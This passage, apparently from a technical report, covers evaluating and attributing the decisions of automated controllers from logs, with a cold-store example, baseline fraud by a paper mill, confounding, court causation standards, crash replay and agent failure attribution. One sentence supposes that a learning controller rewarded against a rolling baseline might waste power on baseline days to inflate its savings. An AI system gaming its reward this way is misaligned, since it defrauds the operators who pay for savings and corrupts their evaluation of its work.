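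Either figure can be right, depending on the complaint. If one operator's controller had the wrong settings, the but-for world changes only that operator's warehouse, and the relevant loss is $7.90. If the supplier sold the same faulty software to the whole region, the but-for world changes every warehouse, and adding up claims of $7.90 from each owner would then overstate the total loss about elevenfold.

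Traffic routing has the same problem. A navigation system's logs may show that the few drivers it sent down a side street arrived early, but a policy that sent everyone there would congest the street. In online advertising, the effect is also delayed. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) considers changes to the minimum prices in ad auctions. Replaying the old auctions under new minimums treats the market as fixed, but the new minimums would change how fast advertisers spent their budgets, and so who competed in later auctions.

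The paper recommends a switchback experiment, which alternates the whole market between policies. Luo and colleagues used the same idea in their alternate-day tests on cooling plants. Someone judging past conduct can look for accidental switchbacks, such as a software fault that returned every warehouse to the old rule for a week. Effects that build up slowly, such as a competitor's decision to invest, may not appear in so short a period.

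The analyst could also treat the whole region on one day as a single record. This captures the price effect but leaves little overlap. If ten warehouses each pre-cool independently with probability 0.2, all ten do so on about one hot day in 10 million.

*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about market structure, an analyst can work out the total effect of a reform, including how the market would respond, from data collected under a single policy. The method adjusts each participant's outcome for its effect on everyone else through the market. But the result concerns the first-order effect of a reform, so it suits a small adjustment better than replacing one controller with another across a region. It also requires a known way of matching supply and demand, which an electricity market may have but a road network usually doesn't.

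### A baseline set by the party it was meant to judge

Sometimes the party being judged deliberately changes the data. The paper mill at Rumford, Maine, used about 95 megawatts and usually generated almost all of it on site. In 2007 it joined a programme that paid large customers in New England to use less grid electricity at busy times. The grid operator measured each reduction against a baseline for the customer's normal use, initially calculated as an average over five business days.

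The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes what the mill did. During its five baseline days in July 2007, it turned down its generator between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. and bought power from the grid instead. It expected to spend an extra $120,000 and to recover the money within a week of joining. After the five days, it ran the generator normally again, so its grid purchases fell back to their usual low level, and the programme's formula counted the fall as a reduction.

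The operator updated the baseline with later data, which should have corrected it, but the rules excluded any day on which the operator had accepted a customer's offer to reduce. This was presumably so that customers who really cut their use would not lower their own baselines. The mill offered reductions every working day, almost always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted the offers and the false baseline stayed in place for more than six months.

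The programme paid $3,336,964.63 for these supposed reductions, and the mill received about $2.8 million of that. The mill agreed that no accepted offer had ever led it to reduce its consumption, but neither admitted nor denied that its conduct was fraud. It accepted a $10 million penalty and agreed to return what it had received. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC settled for about $3 million in total. Another mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, later settled an investigation into its conduct in the same programme, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). It agreed to a $5 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the allegations.

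The meter readings behind the Rumford baseline were accurate, but the mill knew which days would count and could control what happened on them, so no improvement to the averaging formula would have fixed the baseline. Other data showed that although the mill ran around the clock with steady demand, its grid purchases on the baseline days jumped to 30–45 MW just before 7 a.m. and dropped to 5–10 MW just after 6 p.m. An analyst with the generator's records could have seen why.

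The cold store's supplier could gain from a bad baseline in the same way if its fee depended on savings. If staff had skipped all pre-cooling when they were supposed to be following the old rule to set the baseline, the weather-adjusted baseline would be $81.00 instead of $72.00. The controller's $79.90 would then look like a saving of $1.10 instead of a loss of $7.90. A learning controller rewarded for savings against a rolling baseline might even learn to waste power on the days that set the baseline. An analyst should compare the baseline period with the weeks before anyone knew it would count, check the compressors' run times against the written rule, and find out who could influence which days the baseline left out.

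## Testing whether something missing from the log could overturn the finding

The estimates so far assume what *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "no unmeasured confounder". Suppose this assumption fails in the cold store. The controller received sensor readings of how much warm produce had arrived at each warehouse, but nobody saved them. The load was heavy on half of the 300 hot days. The controller rarely pre-cooled on these heavy-load days, perhaps because the produce already kept the compressors busy.

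| Load on hot days | Controller's action | Site-days | Mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Pre-cooled | 50 | $86 |
| Light | Did not pre-cool | 100 | $81 |
| Heavy | Pre-cooled | 10 | $170 |
| Heavy | Did not pre-cool | 140 | $165 |

The averages in the log are the same as before. The 60 pre-cooled hot days averaged $100 because most had light loads, and the other 240 hot days averaged $130 because most had heavy loads. Yet pre-cooling costs $5 more at either load. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The old rule would have pre-cooled on all 300 hot days, at an average of $128, which would have brought its average over the whole log to $80.40 per site-day. The controller averaged $79.90, so it did $0.50 better than the old rule, although it looks $7.90 worse from the log.

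The earlier estimators can't detect this. Weights estimated from the log, a cost model and the doubly robust combination all give $7.90, and the doubly robust interval, roughly $5.00 to $10.80, excludes the true value. A longer log would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. More powerful models don't solve the problem either. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in which deep-learning systems learned from the records of a game-playing agent. The agent had seen its opponent's position, but the records left it out. Shots to the centre therefore looked more effective than they were, and none of the standard systems learned an effective policy.

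### What the controller's own probabilities can fix

If the software stored the probability of each action when it acted, an analyst can get the right answer without knowing the load. The controller pre-cooled with probability 1/3 under a light load and 1/15 under a heavy one, so the correct weights are 3 and 15 instead of 5:

(50 × 3 × $86 + 10 × 15 × $170) / 300 = $128

The ten heavy days now count as 150, the actual number of heavy days. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, describe an "oracle statistician" who can see the confounders and weights each record by its true probability. The oracle statistician uses the confounders only to find the probabilities, so an analyst who has the probabilities can do the same calculation.

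This remedy is rarely available for human decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that doctors act on what they see and what patients tell them, and medical records usually omit this information. No record contains the probability that a doctor would have chosen differently, and nobody can rerun the decision. Software can calculate and store that probability for its own choices. But Namkoong and colleagues note that automated systems also use unlogged inputs. An analyst who has to estimate the probabilities from such a log will get 0.2 for every hot day, and can't recover the true ones by replaying the model if the load readings are gone.

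Stored probabilities can also show that the log is incomplete. If the log describes two days identically but records a probability of 1/3 for an action on one day and 1/15 for the same action on the other, the controller must have used something that the log omits.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The ten heavy days account for $85 of the $128, and the effective sample size for hot days falls from 60 to about 33. If the controller had never pre-cooled under a heavy load, there would be no overlap on those days, and no weighting could fix that. The stored probabilities are also wrong for any day when a manager overrode the controller.

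### Logged inputs that the alternative could not use

Suppose instead that the log does include the load. An analyst might still drop that column, because the old rule looked only at the forecast. This would bring back the original error. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study policies that can't use some of the logged inputs, and show that the correct weight for a single decision is

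w = π(a | what the alternative could see) / b(a | everything the controller saw)

The old rule pre-cools on every hot day with probability 1, so a pre-cooled hot day gets a weight of 3 or 15, depending on the load. Without the load column, both weights become 5 and the estimate goes back to $100.

The restriction can be legal as well as technical. Kim and colleagues mention credit limits and child welfare screening, where the law may bar a new policy from using a person's protected characteristics. If the old system used those characteristics, the analyst still needs them to calculate the weights, even if a court has ruled that the system should not have used them.

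### Checking against the previous summer

The earlier before-and-after comparison can reveal the hidden load, because the old rule pre-cooled on every hot day last summer. If half of those days had heavy loads, last summer's hot days would have cost $128 on average instead of the $100 in this summer's log. With 200 hot days, last summer's average would have a standard error of about $3, so chance could not plausibly explain a $28 gap. Adjusting last summer's costs for this summer's weather would also give the correct $80.40 for the old rule.

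In the earlier version of the case, last summer's hot days did cost $100, which was evidence against a hidden confounder. But that figure could have been a coincidence, because the hot days would also have cost $100 on average if pre-cooling saved nothing and only one in six of them had a heavy load.

### How strong the confounder would have to be

Without an earlier period to check, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the finding. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces the method to a dispute about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. The next year Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain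 the link, such a predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Few people thought that likely, so the case against smoking became stronger.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a finding that was overturned. Studies had suggested that beta carotene, an antioxidant found in vegetables, protected people against lung cancer, but a large randomised trial in 1994 found 18 percent more lung cancer among men who received it. The earlier studies probably showed a benefit because people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

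Zhao and colleagues use the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far the true odds of an action can be from the odds estimated from the log. Write b(x) for the estimated probability of pre-cooling in logged situation x, and b(x, u) for the true probability given an unlogged factor u as well. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [b(x, u) / (1 − b(x, u))] / [b(x) / (1 − b(x))] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. The estimated probability of pre-cooling on a hot day is 0.2, which is odds of 1:4. If Λ is 2, the true odds can be anywhere between 1:8 and 1:2, so the true probability is between 1/9 and 1/3 and the weight is between 3 and 9. The model places no restriction on what u is or how it affects costs.

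To find the worst case for the old rule, the analyst gives the most expensive pre-cooled days the largest allowed weights and the cheapest days the smallest. This requires only the logged costs, not knowledge of what caused them. Suppose that only hot days have hidden confounding, and that ten of the pre-cooled hot days cost exactly $170 each and the other fifty cost exactly $86 each. For any Λ, each $170 day gets a weight of 1 + 4Λ and each $86 day gets 1 + 4/Λ. The analyst then self-normalises the weights, as Zhao and colleagues do, by dividing each one by their sum.

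The old rule loses its advantage at a Λ of about 2.65, when its average hot-day cost reaches $126.33. The finding therefore fails if the true probability of pre-cooling could be as low as 9 percent or as high as 40 percent on days when the estimate from the log is 20 percent. The true Λ is 3.5, because the odds of pre-cooling under a heavy load were 1 to 14 instead of 1 to 4.

Dorn and Guo show that this bound is usually too pessimistic, because it allows weights that contradict the log. At a Λ of 2.65, the worst-case weights add up to about 241, although the log contains 300 hot days. If the analyst requires them to add up to 300, the finding holds until Λ reaches about 3.35.

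| Λ | Old rule's worst-case cost, simple bound | Old rule's worst-case cost, weights adding up to 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $72.00 | $72.00 |
| 2 | $77.25 | $75.36 |
| 2.65 | $79.90 | $77.54 |
| 3.35 | $82.10 | $79.90 |
| 3.5 | $82.50 | $80.40 |

In this example, the tighter bound at 3.5 equals the true cost. These figures leave out sampling error, which matters when only ten days cost $170. Zhao and colleagues account for it by bootstrapping the worst-case calculation, which would make the finding fail at a smaller Λ.

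### Deciding what strength is plausible

Nobody can estimate the true Λ from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests leaving out each logged input in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds change, because a hidden input is probably about as influential as the logged ones.

That advice would mislead the cold-store analyst. Leaving out the weather changes the estimated odds of pre-cooling by a factor of at most 1.67. An expert could truthfully testify that overturning the finding would take a confounder considerably stronger than the weather, and the court might be reassured, even though the load was that strong. In the earlier variant where the log included the overnight electricity price, leaving it out would have changed the odds by a factor of about 12. So the benchmark depends heavily on which inputs someone happened to log.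 A list of the sensors connected to the controller would be better evidence.

Experts should also say how they define the strength of confounding. The model above compares the true odds with the average odds for similar days. Namkoong and colleagues instead compare the odds under two values of the hidden factor. By that measure, the confounding in the cold store has a strength of 7, because the odds were 1 to 2 under a light load and 1 to 14 under a heavy one.

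A finding can also pass a sensitivity test and fail for another reason. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to evaluate a learned policy for prescribing drugs against blood clots. The policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the study's outcome scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee also calculated an E-value of 18.37. The E-value measures how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result, so the finding looked very robust to hidden confounding.

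But the outcome was mainly disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill patients were when they arrived. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from the patients' initial condition, the policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, which is consistent with no advantage (p = 0.291). The records included the patients' initial condition, so a test for unrecorded factors could not find the problem. The subtraction may also remove part of a real benefit, but Rhee estimates that it removes no more than about 27 percent, whereas 75 percent of the apparent advantage disappeared. This E-value deserves little weight because Rhee calculated it from the ratio of the advantage to its standard error, so a larger registry would raise it even if the confounding stayed the same.

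### Hidden confounding over many decisions

When decisions are linked, errors in the weights multiply. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect. In a cold-store version, suppose half of the warehouses have good insulation, but nobody recorded which ones. A manager pre-cools on 59 percent of days in those warehouses and on 41 percent of days in the rest, and pre-cooling makes no difference to cost. Of the warehouses pre-cooled ten days in a row, 97 percent have good insulation. Among those pre-cooled 30 days in a row, warehouses with good insulation would outnumber the others by about 33,000 to 1. The log would therefore make constant pre-cooling look excellent, although the manager's preference was slight.

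If a hidden factor affects every decision, the worst-case range quickly becomes too wide to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues get much narrower ranges by assuming that it affects only one decision, which the analyst can identify. They simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with unrecorded illnesses influencing only the first decision about antibiotics. With their method, they could confirm that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed strength of confounding up to 5.6, which is above the true strength of 5.0, while a simpler bound failed at 1.75. The assumption might suit a plant where a manager chooses an operating mode once, at the start of the season, and software makes every later decision from logged inputs, but it doesn't suit a controller that reads an unlogged sensor every day.

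Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step of an endless process. They avoid the multiplication by weighting states instead of sequences, as in the earlier method of Liu and colleagues. They assume that past actions don't influence the hidden factor, which can be fixed for each unit or drawn afresh at random at every step. Without this assumption, they warn, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". In a cold store, insulation and truck arrivals would probably satisfy the assumption, but the temperature inside the stored goods would not, because it depends on earlier pre-cooling.

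*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) gives bounds for a limited number of decisions, with a new confounder at each decision. Earlier methods could not compute bounds for this case in practice.

### Negative controls

Other records may contain indirect evidence of the missing variable. Suppose the warehouses keep a gate log of truck arrivals, and it shows a busy gate on 80 percent of heavy-load days and 20 percent of light-load days. The trucks were booked in advance, so pre-cooling can't have affected their arrival. If the pre-cooled days were otherwise like the rest, the gate should have been busy equally often on pre-cooled days and other days.

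In the example, the gate was busy on 30 percent of the pre-cooled hot days and 55 percent of the others. The difference is 3.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the two groups of days were not alike. Gate traffic serves here as a negative control, a variable that the action cannot affect, so any apparent effect must come from something else. Finding no difference in the control is reassuring only about confounders that would have affected it. For example, it would not rule out a broken door seal, which has no effect on how busy the gate is.

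### Proxies

The gate log can also help correct the estimate, but the analyst can't treat it as the load. Comparing busy days with each other and quiet days with each other raises the estimated cost of pre-cooled hot days from $100 to only $106.67, because many busy days had light loads and some quiet days had heavy ones.

A second imperfect record allows a full correction. Suppose the staff roster shows an extra shift on 90 percent of heavy-load days and 10 percent of light-load days. The pre-cooled hot days then divide as follows.

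| Roster | Site-days | Mean cost | Share with a busy gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra shift | 14 | $140.00 | 58.6% |
| Normal shift | 46 | $87.83 | 21.3% |

The analyst looks for one figure for quiet days and another for busy days that reproduce both mean costs. The only solution is $58 for quiet days and $198 for busy ones. These figures average $86 over light-load days and $170 over heavy-load days, which are the true costs of pre-cooling, although no actual day cost $58 or $198. The gate was busy on half of all hot days, so pre-cooling on all of them would have cost an average of ($58 + $198) / 2 = $128 a day. Rawat lists such formulas, called bridge functions, among the main ways to evaluate a policy when a log contains only proxies for a hidden variable.

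The method itself relies on two untestable conditions. At any given load, the gate record must be unrelated to the roster and to the controller's decision, and the roster must be unrelated to cost. The second condition fails if extra staff leave the dock doors open for longer. The estimate also depends heavily on 14 site-days, and weaker proxies would make it even less stable.

### Instruments

An instrument, like the random signal added to the cooling commands in the closed-loop example, can reveal the effect of pre-cooling even when the log doesn't record the load. Suppose a software trial made the controller more likely to pre-cool on a randomly chosen half of the hot days, so that it pre-cooled on 30 percent of those days instead of 10 percent. The trial days would cost $124.50 on average and the others $123.50. Dividing the $1 difference in cost by the 0.2 difference in the pre-cooling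 rate gives the correct effect, an extra $5 per pre-cooled day.

But with only 300 hot days, that estimate has a standard error of about $24, so it can't rule out the $30 saving that appears in the log. To reduce the standard error to $5, the analyst would need nearly 7,000 hot days.

Jin and colleagues add that credible instruments are hard to find, and that a simple on-off instrument usually identifies the effect only for "compliers", which here are the days when the trial changed the controller's decision. The old rule would have pre-cooled on every hot day, so to evaluate it the analyst has to assume that the effect was the same on the other hot days.

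An operator with several sites may be able to combine these sources. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) develops methods for cases where no single dataset is enough, for example because one site has useful proxies and another has an instrument. The analyst has to specify which relationships are the same at every site. If one warehouse is much better insulated than the others, its trial may give a wrong estimate of how pre-cooling affects them.

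## Judging a single incident

Suppose the evidence shows that the controller did worse than the old rule on average, and no plausible hidden confounder could overturn that finding. A customer whose produce spoiled on one hot day still has to show that the controller caused that loss.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid and colleagues illustrate the distinction between decision and attribution with two questions about a woman called Ann. In the first, Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would cure it. A good trial answers this question, which is about the effects of causes. If 30 percent of patients recover within half an hour with aspirin and 12 percent without, she should take it. In the second, Ann took aspirin, her headache went away, and she wonders whether the aspirin was responsible. Even a perfect trial can't fully answer this question, which is about the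 causes of effects, because nobody knows whether Ann would have recovered anyway.

The trial does set a minimum for the probability that aspirin cured Ann. Of every 100 patients like her who take aspirin, 30 recover, and at most 12 of those would have recovered without it. Aspirin therefore cured at least 18 of the 30, so the probability is at least 60 percent.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let Y₁ be 1 if a load spoils under the controller, and let Y₀ be 1 if it would spoil under the old rule. The probability of causation is the chance that Y₀ = 0, given that Y₁ = 1:

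PC = 1 − P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 1) / P(Y₁ = 1)

The log can't show how many loads would spoil under both policies, but they can't outnumber the loads that would spoil under the old rule. So

PC ≥ 1 − P(Y₀ = 1) / P(Y₁ = 1) = 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the risk ratio, the controller's risk divided by the old rule's. If the ratio is below 1, the bound is simply zero.

Suppose loads spoil on 3 percent of hot days under the controller and would spoil on 1 percent under the old rule. In 10,000 hot days, 300 loads spoil, and at most 100 of them would have spoiled anyway, so the probability of causation is at least 67 percent. If the controller's risk is 1.5 percent, 150 loads spoil and the lower bound falls to 33 percent. Causation may still be likely, because the old rule's 100 losses could all have fallen on other days, in which case the controller caused all 150.

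The true probability equals the bound only if the controller never saved a load that the old rule would have lost. This condition is doubtful for a cold store, because pre-cooling on every hot day would work the compressors harder, and a breakdown could spoil goods that would otherwise have been safe.

### What the bound requires

The two risks must be causal. A hidden confounder that distorts the average comparison distorts the bound too.

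The risks must also fit everything known about the incident, starting with the logged action. The controller pre-cooled on 20 percent of hot days. Its 3 percent risk could be an average of 1 percent on those days and 3.5 percent on the others. If the customer's load spoiled on a day with pre-cooling, the old rule would have done the same, so the probability of causation is zero (assuming that earlier days had no effect). If it spoiled on a day without pre-cooling, the bound is 1 − 1/3.5, or 71 percent. The 67 percent figure applies to neither case. Narrowing the comparison to similar rooms or similar goods could change the bound again, and each side has a reason to choose the group that favours it.

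The risks are also hard to estimate because losses are rare. The log has only 60 pre-cooled hot days. If the risk on such days is 1 percent, there is a 55 percent chance that none of the 60 had a spoiled load, and the estimated risk ratio would then be infinite. An expert would need records from many more warehouses.

With enough data, this uncertainty becomes manageable. In the study of a million diabetic patients mentioned at the start, the risk ratio for benfluorex was 3.1, with a 95 percent interval of 2.4 to 4.0. The bound for a patient with valve disease who took the drug is then 68 percent, with an interval of 58 to 75 percent. These figures assume that the study's fairly crude adjustments removed the confounding and that the patient resembled those in the study.

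### Doubling of risk in court

Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not. A risk ratio above 2 puts the lower bound on the probability of causation above 50 percent, so some courts have treated a doubling of risk as a threshold. In 1995 the US Ninth Circuit considered claims that Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, had caused birth defects. It held that the plaintiffs' epidemiological studies would have to show a risk ratio above 2, and said that a lower ratio tends to disprove causation. It accepted, however, that a plaintiff could combine a lower ratio with other evidence.

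The first half of this rule is sound if the conditions above hold, but Dawid and colleagues point out that the second half is a mistake, because a ratio below 2 shows only that statistics alone can't establish causation.

Even a ratio above 2 isn't enough if the court doubts the study. Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, distinguishes the probability a study reports from the confidence a judge or jury should have in it. Suppose a judge is 70 percent confident in the estimate of 3 percent against 1 percent, and otherwise thinks the controller made no difference to any load. The judge's overall lower bound is 0.7 × 67 percent, or about 47 percent. Barnes warns that there is no scientific way to work out the 70 percent. The statistician's margin of error covers only chance variation in the sample, not errors such as a missing variable.

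In *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital Center* (1990), a Maryland case that Barnes discusses, the court treated negligence as having cut a patient's chance of surviving meningitis from 40 percent to zero. It denied damages because she would probably have died anyway. On these figures, the probability that the negligence caused her death is exactly 40 percent, because every patient treated this way dies and 40 percent of them would have lived with proper care. Barnes objects that without the negligence the patient would not have died when she did. The disagreement is partly about which outcome to consider. The negligence may well have caused her to die that day, even though she would probably have died of the illness with proper care too.

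### Replaying the incident

The bound uses little of what the log records about the incident itself. Counterfactual replay uses more, in three steps:

1. Infer the chance events behind the logged run, such as an open door or a late truck.
2. Replace the controller's policy with the alternative.
3. Run the system again with the same chance events.

In the closed-loop example, the room's next temperature, in degrees above target, is 0.9 times the current one, minus 0.5 times the cooling, plus a disturbance. The room was at 2 degrees, the controller applied 1.6 units of cooling, and the next reading was 2.3. The disturbance must have been 2.3 − 1.8 + 0.8 = 1.3. With 2.4 units of cooling and the same disturbance, the reading would have been 1.8 − 1.2 + 1.3 = 1.9. If the goods spoil above 2 degrees, the stronger cooling would have saved them.

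This gives a single answer because only one disturbance fits the reading. But the answer depends on the equation. The earlier room where cooling had no effect fitted the same log equally well, and in that room the reading would still have been 2.3.

### Two models, one incident, different answers

Knowing the exact average effect of every action isn't enough to judge a single incident. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with an example that has four possible outcomes. The probabilities below are from that paper, with labels added to suit a cold store.

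| Outcome | Logged action | Alternative action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Damaged by frost | 25% | 0% |
| 2. Partly spoiled | 25% | 25% |
| 3. Fully spoiled | 30% | 25% |
| 4. Sound | 20% | 50% |

The load was partly spoiled. What would have happened to it under the alternative?

In model A, a random number between 0 and 1 determines the outcome, and outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 occupy consecutive stretches of that range in that order. The logged outcome was "partly spoiled", which runs from 0.25 to 0.50 under the logged action, so the number must have been in that stretch. Under the alternative, any number in that stretch gives "fully spoiled", so the alternative would have been worse.

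Model B is identical except that the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The number must again have been between 0.25 and 0.50, but that range now gives "sound" under the alternative, so the alternative would have saved the load. Both models reproduce every percentage in the table, so no log or experiment, however large, could distinguish them.

Oberst and Sontag rule out model A with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, the alternative policy can change the observed outcome to another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Here the alternative leaves the probability of partial spoilage unchanged and lowers that of full spoilage, so a partly spoiled load can't become a fully spoiled one.

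They then propose a model that satisfies this condition, the Gumbel-max model. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To replay an incident, the analyst infers which random numbers could have produced the observed outcome, keeps them, and changes only the probabilities. In the example, the load would still have been partly spoiled with probability 1/1.3, or 77 percent, and sound with probability 23 percent. The 23 percent depends on the choice of model as much as on the data, because model B also satisfies counterfactual stability and gives 100 percent.

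### A replay that was wrong but useful

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis. The logged policy was close to the best possible but took a random action 5 percent of the time. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, then learned a new treatment policy from 1,000 patients' records.

Importance weighting and a learned model both rated the new policy above the logged one, although it was much worse. Counterfactual replay was just as optimistic, but it also paired each logged patient with replayed versions of that patient, which would give doctors specific cases to check. For about 10 percent of the patients, the records showed a death and the replay predicted survival. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor with the full chart could see the danger, but the model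 could not account for it. The experiment supports using replay to choose incidents for expert review, but not to judge them.

### Bounds instead of one answer

An expert can avoid choosing a single model by working out the range of answers across all models that fit. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derive formulas for this range in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They keep counterfactual stability and add a second assumption, monotonicity. Under this assumption, the observed outcome can't be less likely in the replay than it ordinarily is under the alternative, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't be more likely. This rules out model B, which raises the chance of a sound load from 50 to 100 percent.

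| Assumption | Chance that the load would have been sound |
| --- | --- |
| Model A | 0% |
| Model B | 100% |
| Gumbel-max model | 23% |
| Any model with counterfactual stability | 0–100% |
| Any model with stability and monotonicity | 0–50% |

Neither assumption can be tested, but Lally and colleagues argue that they are reasonable and let a domain expert drop them. How useful the bounds are depends on how random the system is. In a simulated grid where moves were fairly predictable, the bounds on each step's probabilities were about 8 percentage points wide on average, compared with 55 points in a more random version of the same grid.

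Their 2025 method assumes that the analyst knows the true probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for error in estimating them from a log. In the more predictable grid, the average bounds on a policy's score were 183 and 398 with 10,000 logged runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Knowing the probabilities exactly would have narrowed them only to 249 and 387. Most of the uncertainty remaining with a million runs was therefore about the causal model, and more data would not reduce that part.

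The 2026 method also finds the fewest action changes that would have achieved a given average result under every model in the range. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire on most replayed paths, but reaching the goal on most of them took two changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. An expert who relied on it could blame a single decision even though correcting it might not have prevented the loss.

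### Reconstructing crashes

Crash investigators also replay single incidents, and they can take much of their model from physics. In a study published in 2021, engineers at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then reran each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. This was an easy test. For example, if the original driver ran a red light, any substitute that stops at red lights removes the conflict. In 39 simulations the software replaced the driver who had to respond, which is a harder test. It avoided 82 percent of these crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind and the result did not change.

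Waymo's researchers built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", to judge whether a person could have done as well. The model starts to react when another road user's behaviour departs far enough from what a driver would expect, and its timing is fitted to human reactions in real traffic conflicts. In a 2022 comparison on a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 62.5 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. Waymo's software prevented 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent.

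NIEON turns part of the "careful and competent driver" standard into a test that an analyst can run. The test is demanding because no real driver watches every conflict from the start. If NIEON would also have crashed, that is good evidence that an attentive human could not have avoided the collision by reacting sooner. But NIEON models reactions to a conflict that has already begun, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have avoided the conflict by slowing down earlier.

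Studies of past crashes also have a selection problem. They can count the deaths the software would have prevented, but not the new ones it might have caused on journeys that ended safely.

Another objection is that the other road users would have behaved differently. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart. In the real incident, the front driver brakes, the rear driver brakes equally hard one second later, and they stop 5 metres apart. The analyst replaces the front driver with software that would have braked a second sooner. If the simulation replays the rear car's recorded movements, that car brakes two seconds after the one in front and hits it. A real driver would probably have responded to the earlier brake lights and stopped in time.

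The analyst can instead simulate the rear driver with a behaviour model, but the result then depends on how quickly that driver reacts. An expert should simulate the crash with several reaction times and report the one at which the outcome changes. In this example, the software's car avoids the crash if the driver behind reacts within 1.33 seconds.

### Finding the decisive step in an AI agent's log

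Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when an agent fails after dozens of messages and software commands. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Several steps can qualify, so researchers conventionally choose the earliest. Work on *DoVer*, a debugging tool, found that several changes could each repair the same run, and the *DoVer* paper describes the search for a single cause as often ill-posed.

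The choice of step can also depend on a view about responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses the error. Correcting either step would save the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such a failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

Most tests of automated attribution compare a language model's answer with a human expert's label. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known collection, Who&When, which contains failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the best original results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the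 same collection. The last three rows below come from TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

| Test | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs, best models in 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs, best models in 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
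| TraceElephant, full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full log and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Newer models are clearly better, but they still choose the wrong step in most long runs. The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the 39.3 percent probably means 11 correct answers out of 28. Recording the agents' inputs and setup as well as their outputs helped far more than allowing reruns did. The labels are also uncertain, since TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on the decisive step before they discussed their differences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

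A high score can also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on the data they examined. They then used replay to look for a step after which the task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked where it stopped. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, naming the last step did little better than chance.

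### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

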